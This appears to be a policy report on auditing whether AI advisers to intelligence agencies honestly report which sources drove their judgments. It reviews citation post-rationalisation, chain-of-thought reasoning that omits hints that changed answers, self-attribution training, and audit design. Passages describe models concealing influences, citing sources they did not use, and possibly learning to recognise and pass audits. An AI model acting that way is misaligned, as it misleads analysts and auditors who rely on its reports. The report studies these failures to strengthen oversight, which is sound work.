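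Deleting a sentence can change one model's answer without changing another's. Lei and Liu examined cases where deleting a key sentence left one model's answer unchanged. In 6 of the 10 pairings with a model from a different family, the same deletion changed the second model's answers more often than deleting the harmless sentence did. An agency that switches suppliers would therefore have to repeat its audits.

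*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) shows when removal can be trusted to find evidence. Using models that choose among fixed answers, it compares removal with a method that predicts removal scores from how much attention the model gives each passage. Both were scored on how often their top-ranked passage was one that people had marked as evidence. When deleting a single marked passage clearly lowered the probability of the answer, removal trailed the newer method by only 1 to 5 percentage points in the two models examined. When no single deletion did, because other passages repeated the evidence or the model already knew the answer, removal trailed by 20 to 42 points. However, the newer method is designed to find evidence relevant to the question, whether or not the model relied on it, so it can help an auditor choose passages to test but can't replace the removal test.

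A large fall in the estimate, well beyond what the controls produce, is good evidence that the answer depended on the source, but the absence of a fall is much weaker evidence that it did not. The adviser may have ignored the source, or it may have found the same claim elsewhere, already had it, or changed its estimate by too little for the auditor to detect. In the missile example, if there were enough runs to establish it, the auditor can write that removing the old study changed the estimate by less than 3 points while the other three sources were present, but would be guessing to write that the adviser did not use the study.

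## Can an AI system report which sources it relied on?

Removing sources takes many runs, and the auditor has to know what to remove. It would be much simpler to ask the adviser. Suppose the one in the missile example ended its answer with its own source summary statement:

> My estimate of 70% rests mainly on the satellite image. The informant's report fits the image but made little difference.

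This is a self-attribution, an AI system's own statement of which sources its answer relied on. It is wrong here, because the estimate falls to 50% without the image but to 35% without the informant's report and the news story that repeats it. The adviser had seen neither result when it wrote the statement. It had produced one answer from one set of documents, so its statement was a prediction, with no guarantee of being true, of what it would have answered from a different set.

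### Citations attached after the answer

A citation is the shortest way for an AI system to report a source it relied on, but it can mislead. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin", then find a document that mentions Berlin and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), an early account of the problem, calls this post-rationalisation. It counts a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and the model depended on the document to produce it. Citations that a separate program adds to a finished answer can be faithful only by luck.

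Researchers tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model whose developer had trained it to cite sources in its answers. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a document it had not cited for that statement, and asked again. Those words alone don't support the statement. Yet among answers that repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant one that the model had left uncited the first time.

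*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a small Qwen model and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

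The planted words moved 14% to 15% of citations on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set drawn from other web pages. The researchers also planted words in passages that the answer already cited for something else. In the control, where nothing was planted, the model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, so the planting did not make it cite them more often.

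Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and one agent's were slightly less faithful. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points or more. The result makes sense because the reward depended on the answer and did not fall when an agent cited the wrong passage.

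These experiments show that wording alone can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the original answer came from memory. The model may well have used the Ledger article and then picked its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it is arguably following the instruction to answer from the passages. Changing the facts in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did, is a better way to measure answers from memory.

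*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values during a run to see which ones affect the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same people or things. That would explain why a few planted words work so well. But the study covered only one small model with one document at a time, and it didn't establish whether the same parts of the model choose citations and produce answers.

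### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text fully recorded what led to the answer, an auditor could just read it.

To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours option B, or a tag in the question's metadata that gives B as the answer. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

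In an early experiment from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. To extend that work, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with six kinds of hint. The models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%).

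People who use an AI adviser often see only its final answer, which tells them less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

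In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning mentioned the hint 93% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. These figures are rough because Young's software only searched for keywords such as "professor" or "pattern", so it would miss paraphrases and count keywords used for other purposes. A few of the models' wrong answers might also have been the same without the hint.

These hints came with the question, but an AI adviser gets most of its evidence from searches and other tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether that difference matters in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, for example on whether a county should resettle refugees. The information was either in the user's message or in identical text returned by a tool. They then counted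 how many of the answers that followed the preference had reasoning that recorded a decision to do so.

All 15 models recorded the decision in their reasoning less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when they read a plain summary. They recorded it least often when a tool supplied raw material, which is how an AI system that advises analysts mostly gets its information.

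Gema and colleagues also tested something close to a sourcing rule by instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. They compared how often answers followed a preference from each of the two channels without recording it. The instruction narrowed the gap between the channels in seven models but widened it in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because reporting got worse, with more answers following the user's message without recording it. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably help either.

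Researchers disagree about what such omissions mean. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that written reasoning is not a sufficient explanation without further checks, though they would keep it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text has to leave out much of what happens inside a model, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. When they gave models a larger budget for their answers, the models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. They also found that a hint could change the answer by influencing the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

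This is a fair defence of written reasoning in general, but it doesn't justify a source summary statement that leaves out the informant. Such a statement fails its readers, whether we call it false or incomplete.

Hint tests are also artificial, but the problem occurs outside them too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests models' explanations without planted hints. It reports reasoning that gives the wrong cause for a choice, and reasoning that omits important parts of the decision.

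### Training a model to report what mattered

The most direct study of self-attribution, *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026), asked models to end each answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON:". The line had to name any information in the prompt that the answer depended on, or read "none" if the model had answered from its own knowledge.

The researchers tested whether a suggestion influenced a model's answer by asking the same question without it. Suppose a user asks who Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas* and suggests J.R. Ewing, and the model answers "J.R. Ewing". The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model answers "J.R. Ewing" at most once, they label the suggestion influential. If it does so at least three times, they label the suggestion non-influential, and if it does so twice, they discard the case. They also label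 a suggestion non-influential when the model doesn't adopt it.

A model can then err by omitting information that influenced its answer or by crediting information that didn't. Zhou and colleagues measured both with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential cases that the model credits and the share of non-influential cases that it leaves uncredited. A model that always or never credits the suggestion scores 0.5. The table gives results for user suggestions on 1,708 trivia questions and common misconceptions. The last two rows show models after the training described below.

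| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

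None of the eleven frontier models in the study scored above 0.66. Nine of them credited between 1% and 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. However, suggestions changed these models' answers fairly rarely. Wrong suggestions did so on at most about 12% of the misconception questions and 6% of the trivia questions.

The training method, called CREDIT, reuses the labels from the withholding test:

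1. The model answers thousands of questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI system's answer.
2. The researchers withhold the information and label it influential or not.
3. They leave the model's reasoning and answer alone, but replace its last line with a correct one. For influential information, the new line names the source and adds, "I would not have given this answer without it".
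4. They train the model further on these corrected responses.

The labels come from the model's own behaviour, so no human has to provide them. On the main test set, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.80 to 0.90 for Qwen3-14B. Two other small models reached 0.87 and 0.85.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. A model seldom adopts a wrong suggestion unless the suggestion influenced it, so a crude rule that attributes the answer to the user whenever it matches the suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89. Cases where the answer matches are harder, because the model may have known the answer already. In those cases, the trained versions of the three main models scored between 0.69 and 0.82, up from 0.49 to 0.68. This gain matters to analysts, who need to know whether an adviser has confirmed a suspicion or merely repeated it.

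Other approaches did much worse. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. The reasoning then did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but the model's final line stayed at 0.50. Untrained models given a stricter instruction, to name only information that had changed their answer, also did much worse than trained models.

### How far the training carries over

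The gains carried over only partly to kinds of information that the models had not been trained on. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer was hidden in the question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when a user claimed to be an expert. Both gains shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts. On longer passages from another test that argue for wrong answers to science questions, its score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

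After training, Qwen3-8B barely improved at crediting notes in the operator's standing instructions. When such a note stated the answer, the trained model almost always followed it but credited it in only 2% of the cases where it influenced the answer. An agency would want to know about this influence, since a vendor usually writes those instructions and analysts seldom see them.

Training a version of the model only on user suggestions made it worse at reporting tool outputs. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nobody. The three main trained models also did worse when a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, scoring between 0.75 and 0.79. On these prompts, the two Qwen models credited another AI system's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it had influenced them.

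The remaining errors look much like ordinary human ones. In 48 of 50 sampled false credits, the model credited information that merely agreed with what it would have answered anyway. For example, a user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model gave that answer all four times without the suggestion, yet its last line credited the user. In 32 of 50 sampled omissions, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. In another omission, the model's reasoning named the metadata tag that had supplied its answer, but its last line read "none".

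Zhou and colleagues count information as non-influential if it reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway, even though the model may have used it internally. So "RELIED ON: none" means at most that withholding the information wouldn't have changed the answer, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model ignored the information.

The labels also share the weaknesses of removing one source at a time. In the missile example, they would mark both the informant's report and the news story as having no influence, and a model trained on them would learn to credit neither. The developer would have to withhold both sources together to teach the model the right statement.

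The questions in the study also had short answers that either changed or didn't. A probability can move by 4 points or by 35, and a "relied on" line of this kind can't show how far it moved. The models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how well the method works on the much larger models an agency would use.

### Do people know what moved them?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gathered the classic evidence on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one on the far right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone who was asked whether position had influenced them said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices from common beliefs about what influences people, rather than from observing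 what influenced them.

Experts also misjudge how they weigh evidence. Heuer, who devised the CIA's test of competing hypotheses, reviewed experiments in which experts described how much weight they gave each factor, and researchers compared those descriptions with weights calculated from the experts' actual judgments. The experts overstated the importance of minor factors and understated how much their judgments depended on a few major ones. An analyst who did the same would credit too many sources in a source summary statement.

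Zhou and colleagues similarly note that people infer the causes of their own behaviour and that a model has to do the same. Their data fit this comparison. A simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer could predict fairly well whether a suggestion had influenced the model, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Adding the trained model's own statement raised the score to 0.87. The statement therefore adds some information, but anyone who can guess which questions are hard could predict much of what it gets right. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the statements are accurate, not that the model can observe its own workings.

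The experiments on people and models used different tasks, so they don't show whether people or models are more accurate. Analysts do have the advantage of reading their sources over days or weeks. An analyst who wrote "roughly even chance" on Monday and "likely" on Tuesday, after the informant's report arrived, has a dated record of its effect on the estimate. An AI adviser that receives all four documents at once has no such record.

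### Replacing the test or narrowing it

Running the model again without a suggestion is a more accurate way to tell whether it relied on that suggestion than asking it. Zhou and colleagues found that one extra answer generated without the suggestion matched their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97. This figure is slightly inflated because the extra answer was one of the four used to set the label, but it is well above the 0.79 to 0.90 that their trained models achieved on user suggestions.

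Self-attribution takes less work than a rerun, since it comes with the answer. It can also be used where a rerun is impractical, for example when a reader has only the finished text or when an agent's early searches have shaped its later ones. An auditor can use the adviser's statement to decide which sources to test first.

Suppose an adviser has 40 documents, of which three mattered, and reports its sources as accurately as the trained Qwen3-14B in the table. It would name about two of the three, along with four or five that didn't matter. At 50 runs per condition, an auditor who tested only the named documents would need about 400 answers, instead of 2,050 to test all 40. But if the errors are independent, the auditor would have about a 60% chance of missing at least one of the three that mattered. With so many documents, the chance would probably be higher, given how the models did with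 only two conflicting pieces.

That might be acceptable for a routine answer. For a key judgment, the auditor would still have to test the documents the adviser left out, and remove related documents together. A statement of "none" is the weakest reason to skip a test, because omission was the most common failure among the frontier models.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes settings, a model's statements about what influenced it should complement outside audits, not replace them. They also warn that the labels used to train a model to disclose an influence could be used to train another model to hide it. An agency that accepted its AI adviser's statements without ever rerunning the adviser could not tell which kind of model it had.

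## Could a sourcing standard for AI advisers be written, imposed and audited?

An agency needs a rule about what its AI adviser must report about sources before it can check those reports. It could borrow from the scorecard for AI systems that a government-sponsored team made from Directive 203, and from the rules that medical and European regulators have written for software whose output people must be able to review.

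### A scorecard based on Directive 203

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) came out of a 2019 exchange programme between government and companies that the Department of Homeland Security sponsored on ODNI's behalf. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes how MAST rates an AI system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of Directive 203's nine standards, much as ODNI's graders rate reports.

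A system that summarises news reports earns a "good" for separating information from judgments if it states how many reports a summary came from, links to them, and comes with documents describing its data, model and purpose. It scores poorly on alternatives if it never offers a second summary when the data are sparse or noisy. Blasch and colleagues also scored three prototype systems, but called these examples notional.

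The scorecard measures what a system displays, so a link to 12 reports earns the same credit whether the summary drew on all 12 or on two. The accuracy standard has a similar gap, because it rewards clear, precise judgments even when they are wrong.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether users of higher-scoring systems trust them more or do better work. They built two systems, each with one version designed to score high and one designed to score low. The first compares a traveller's face with an identity photo, and 146 airport security officers completed the test with it. The second groups and summarises documents, and 23 intelligence analysts used it to investigate a terrorist threat in an invented city and write a short report. The version designed to score high let the analysts open the original documents,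 among other additions. Afterwards, the officers and analysts rated their system on each standard, this time from 1 to 4, for a total between 9 and 36.

| | High-scoring design | Low-scoring design |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' scorecard total | 26.5 | 21.0 |
| Officers' accuracy | 77% | 75% |
| Analysts' scorecard total | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Analysts' rating for sourcing | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| Quality of analysts' reports | 2.82 | 3.33 |

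Neither difference in performance was statistically significant. The study had too few analysts to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction, but the officers' result is more informative. Half their cases were easy and half were hard. The software got more than 95% of the easy cases and about 60% of the hard ones right, so it would have scored about 78% on its own. The extra information therefore doesn't seem to have helped officers catch its mistakes, although they took two seconds longer on average.

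Trust rose with scorecard totals, which accounted for 31% to 37% of the variation in officers' trust and 58% to 61% in analysts'. However, the same people gave both ratings in one sitting, and anyone who simply liked the system would probably have rated it higher on both.

The same research group later turned the scorecard into a design method. In *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024), developers set target ratings and then choose features to reach them. The researchers acknowledge that such designs can improve users' perceptions without guaranteeing better results. An agency that relied on the scorecard alone could therefore buy an adviser that appears to be the best sourced but isn't.

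### Rules in medicine and in Europe

In the United States, software that advises doctors can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued three weeks earlier.

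FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the software's intended users and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and have it alert the doctor to missing or corrupted patient data. Even proprietary software should come with an account of its underlying sources. Developers should present the information that matters most to the decision first and make further detail available.

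Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, the agency reasons that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, and do so more when they are in a hurry. Directive 206 instead lets analysts add the sourcing up to 30 days later when the work is urgent. The medical approach seems safer for AI advisers. If readers won't have time to check an answer, someone should have tested the system beforehand.

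The guidance is not binding, but the criteria are law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that meets them is exempt, and the FDA regulates the rest as devices. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to disclose the basis for their software's advice. But the recommendations on the fourth criterion don't include showing that the advice depended on that basis. This matters little for a program that applies a published guideline rule by rule, because anyone can trace its logic, but a language model can display the guideline and reach its recommendation some other way.

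The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that their operation is traceable to a degree that suits their purpose (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The Act also requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The instructions must cover a system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output (European Commission's *Article 13*).

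The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must record the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. This is close to a citation, because an investigator can go back to the images behind an identification. The Act has no such list for other high-risk systems, so the provider of an AI adviser could argue that its log complies even if it doesn't show which documents the adviser retrieved. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests logging each use of the system and keeping track of data versions, which would also help an auditor rerun the system.

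These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an EU amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

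The Act's requirements mostly do not apply to intelligence agencies, because it excludes AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). A commentary on Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, which makes the boundary of this exclusion uncertain. An adviser that serves both an intelligence service and a police force might fall under the Act only for its police work.

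### Six duties for an AI adviser

None of these rules requires an adviser to report what its answer depended on. The American sourcing rules come closer to doing so, and most of them translate quite directly into duties for an AI adviser.

| Duty | What the adviser would have to do | Can an auditor test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Cite what a judgment depends on | Give a numbered citation to every source that affected the judgment | Support, yes. Dependence, only in part |
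| Keep background separate | List other documents apart from the citations | In part |
| Describe source quality | Repeat the strengths and weaknesses stated in the source | Yes for the wording, in part for its effect on the answer |
| Name the key sources | State which sources, grouped by origin, would change the judgment if removed | Yes, if records show the origins |
| Disclose reliance on prior knowledge | Report the answer it gives with no documents | Yes for whole answers, not for single claims |
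| Keep records for a rerun | Save everything that went into the answer | Yes |

An adviser should have to cite more than documents. Directive 206 defines a source as an originator or piece of information that, among other things, "affects" the basis for analysis, and ODNI's examples include quotations and database records. Under that definition, the analyst's remark in a question that the dredging is finished could be a source, and the adviser should cite the question if its answer about the port depends on that remark. The same applies to a fact in the operator's standing instructions.

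A standard for AI could also fix a weakness in the human rules, which don't distinguish between a report that changed a judgment and one that only confirmed it. The adviser could label the confirming sources, and an auditor would test those labels by removing all of these sources at once. If the judgment changed, it depended on at least one of them.

The auditor can check the adviser's descriptor of a source's quality against the original report, as a reviewer would for a human analyst. The auditor can learn more by changing the descriptor and running the question again. Suppose the auditor changes it to say that the missile informant is an officer who read the launch orders himself, and the estimate stays at 70%. The adviser was then probably repeating the descriptor without using it, unless another source had already settled the question.

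The duty to name key sources is the most valuable of the six, and the adviser need not rely on self-attribution to fulfil it. Software can remove each group of sources before the answer reaches the reader, and report the results. For the missile test, the statement might read:

> This estimate of 70% rests on one informant and one satellite image. Without the informant's report and the news story that repeats it, the estimate is 35%. Without the image, it is 50%. With no documents at all, it is 15%.

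The last figure, invented like the others, covers prior knowledge. Nobody can yet reliably tell which individual claims came from a model's memory, so a rule requiring advisers to mark every such claim would be unenforceable. Asking the model the same question without the documents is a cruder check, but any auditor can repeat it.

An adviser that answers from a fixed set of documents must save everything needed for a removal test, including the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. An agent must also save the result of every search. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, likewise want evaluators to record enough for someone else to reproduce a result. An auditor can check the records by picking an answer from six months ago and trying to run it again.

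### An illustrative audit

The audit below is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. It covers answers that give a probability for a main judgment.

1. Freeze the model version, its settings and the documents behind each answer.
2. Draw 50 answers at random from the adviser's log.
3. Group each answer's sources by origin. Assume six groups per answer, two of which the adviser named as key.
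4. Run each question 50 times with all the sources, 50 times without each group in turn, and 50 times with no documents. Put neutral text of the same length in place of whatever is missing.
5. Flag a failure if removing an unnamed group moves the average estimate by at least 5 points and into a different likelihood term. Also flag one if removing a named group moves it by less than 5 points.
6. Repeat every flagged comparison with fresh runs, including the runs with all the sources. Count a failure only if it recurs.

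Each answer needs eight kinds of run, so the audit takes 8 × 50 × 50 = 20,000 runs before any repeats.

The missile answer has three groups of sources: the informant together with the news story, the satellite image, and the old study. Suppose the adviser had named only the image and written that the informant made little difference. It would have been right to name the image, but the answer would fail because removing the informant's group changes the estimate from "likely" to "unlikely".

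Chance should cause few false alarms. With the same 10-point standard deviation as before, the difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of 2 points. If a group has no effect, chance will produce a difference of 5 points or more about 1.2% of the time. The auditor should therefore expect two or three such differences among the 200 unnamed groups in the sample, even if none had an effect. Fewer would also cross into another term, and almost none would recur in the fresh runs.

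The 5-point minimum is important because the likelihood term alone can change by chance. "Likely" begins at 55%, so for an estimate with a true average of 57%, two sets of 50 runs with exactly the same sources would land in different terms about one time in seven.

The test of named sources is stricter. A named group truly worth 10 points will fall below the 5-point threshold in only about 0.6% of first tests, but one worth 6 points will do so in 31%. An adviser that names sources this close to the threshold will fail some tests unfairly, even after repeats. The rule would therefore encourage it to call a source "key" only when the source clearly matters.

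Removing a named source can also leave the judgment unchanged because an independent source makes the same claim, so the auditor should remove both before recording a failure. Testing every pair of groups would catch more of these cases but would take another 37,500 runs, so it makes sense only for the most important judgments. Because "likely" covers such a wide range of probabilities, the auditor should report any unnamed source that shifts the probability by 15 points or more, even if the term stays the same.

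If none of the 50 answers fails, the adviser's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. If five fail, the true rate is probably between 3% and 22%. Auditors can therefore use the sample to identify a bad adviser, but it's too small to show which of two good advisers fails less often.

The auditor shouldn't average the results with other scores either. In Raza and colleagues' framework, a high enough rate of unsafe actions caps the overall safety score, however well the system does on other tests. A sourcing audit could work the same way, so that 39 sound citations would not make up for one concealed key source.

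### Objections to a standard

The number of runs an audit needs is manageable. If an answer takes a minute and the agency can run 100 at once, 20,000 runs take a little over three hours. If an agent researches each answer for an hour, they take more than eight days. The auditor could screen that agent's answers with 10 runs of each kind, a fifth of the work, and follow up only on differences of 10 points or more. This would still catch a source worth 20 points almost 99% of the time. The audit doesn't delay the original answers because it happens afterwards. Software that tests key sources before replying would delay them, but an agency could limit those tests to main judgments.

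Secrecy limits who can audit the system, since the auditor has to see the documents and run it inside the agency's network. Citations are easier to protect than removal results. Directive 206 already lets analysts leave details out of an endnote to keep its classification down, as long as a cleared reader could still find the source, and in some cases an unclassified identifier is enough. Removal results are more sensitive because a reader could infer from "35% without this informant" that the agency has one well-placed informant and little other evidence. An agency might have to keep such figures out of the widely shared version. Readers of that version would then lose the most useful part of the statement, and there doesn't seem to be a way to avoid this.

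Vendors update their models, so an audit of last month's version may not hold for the current one. A purchaser can ask for notice of each update and then do a smaller audit, perhaps of 10 answers and 4,000 runs. The purchaser also needs the old version to remain available for reruns. Directive 206 sets a one-year minimum for keeping changeable sources, which would be a reasonable minimum for models too.

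The hardest objection to answer is that vendors will tune their systems to pass the audit. Some tuning would be harmless, since a vendor that trains its adviser to name the right sources has done what the standard requires. But an adviser could also learn to recognise a test. Drawing answers from real work makes this harder, though the adviser could still notice that documents are missing. An adviser could also stop responding to evidence. One that always answered 67% and reported that no source mattered would pass the audit perfectly but be useless. Auditors therefore also have to check whether the estimates prove accurate, which can take months or years.

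Few people would probably read the extra notes, since readers so rarely open the sources AI systems cite now. This is a good reason to keep statements short. The missile statement above is four sentences long and could replace several notes. The FDA's advice to put the most decision-relevant information first also supports short statements. An audit also protects people who never read the notes, because auditors check the sourcing for them.

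Finally, human analysts don't face this test, although they too can misjudge what influenced them. It would be unfair to reject an AI adviser that fails 5% of the time if analysts fail 20% of the time. An agency could estimate the human rate by giving some teams all the sources for an old question and withholding one group of sources from other teams. Without that estimate, it has no sound basis for choosing a pass mark.

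But there are two reasons to test AI advisers more strictly than analysts. First, an agency can rerun a model on the same report thousands of times, but it can't retest an analyst this way because the analyst would remember the report. Second, a colleague may well catch an analyst who counts repeated reports as independent, but one model may advise thousands of analysts, so the same habit in the model would affect all their work at once.

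### Who could impose it?

The Director of National Intelligence could act without new legislation. ODNI can supplement Directive 206 to cover new kinds of source, as it did in 2024 for public and commercial information. It could require a source summary statement whenever an AI adviser contributed to a main judgment. Directive 206 already makes a deputy director responsible for monitoring compliance and requires agency heads to give their staff the tools they need to comply. An adviser that can't identify its key sources doesn't seem to be such a tool. However, a directive binds agencies, so it would reach vendors only through their contracts with those agencies.

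Those contracts are probably the quickest route, and any large purchaser, such as a bank or a hospital, could use them. A contract can require the vendor to keep old versions available and to let the purchaser withhold any document and rerun the question. It can also require access to the model's probabilities, which some vendors provide only in part. The CIA wants several suppliers, so it could audit competing advisers on the same questions before choosing. A small purchaser would have less bargaining power unless it joined with others or adopted a larger purchaser's terms.

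Regulators have stronger powers over a narrower field. The FDA could ask developers to show that a system's recommendation depended on its stated basis, but its guidance would not be binding. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Under the July amendments, the office can order companies to give it access to their systems, explain them and retain data, and it can appoint outside auditors. Companies that don't comply risk fines. Those powers would be enough for a removal audit, but the duties the office would be enforcing cover logs and transparency and don't require an adviser to name its key sources. The amending law also calls for new technical standards for high-risk systems, which could specify what an adviser's log must contain.

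Courts would become involved after someone had suffered harm. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision involving certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. A judge might ask what the AI advice depended on and order the organisation to find out. One such case could prompt other organisations to keep better records, but judges rarely design testing programmes, and secret intelligence assessments seldom come before them. The vendor might also have retired the model by the time a case was heard, which is another reason to settle the retention period when signing the contract.
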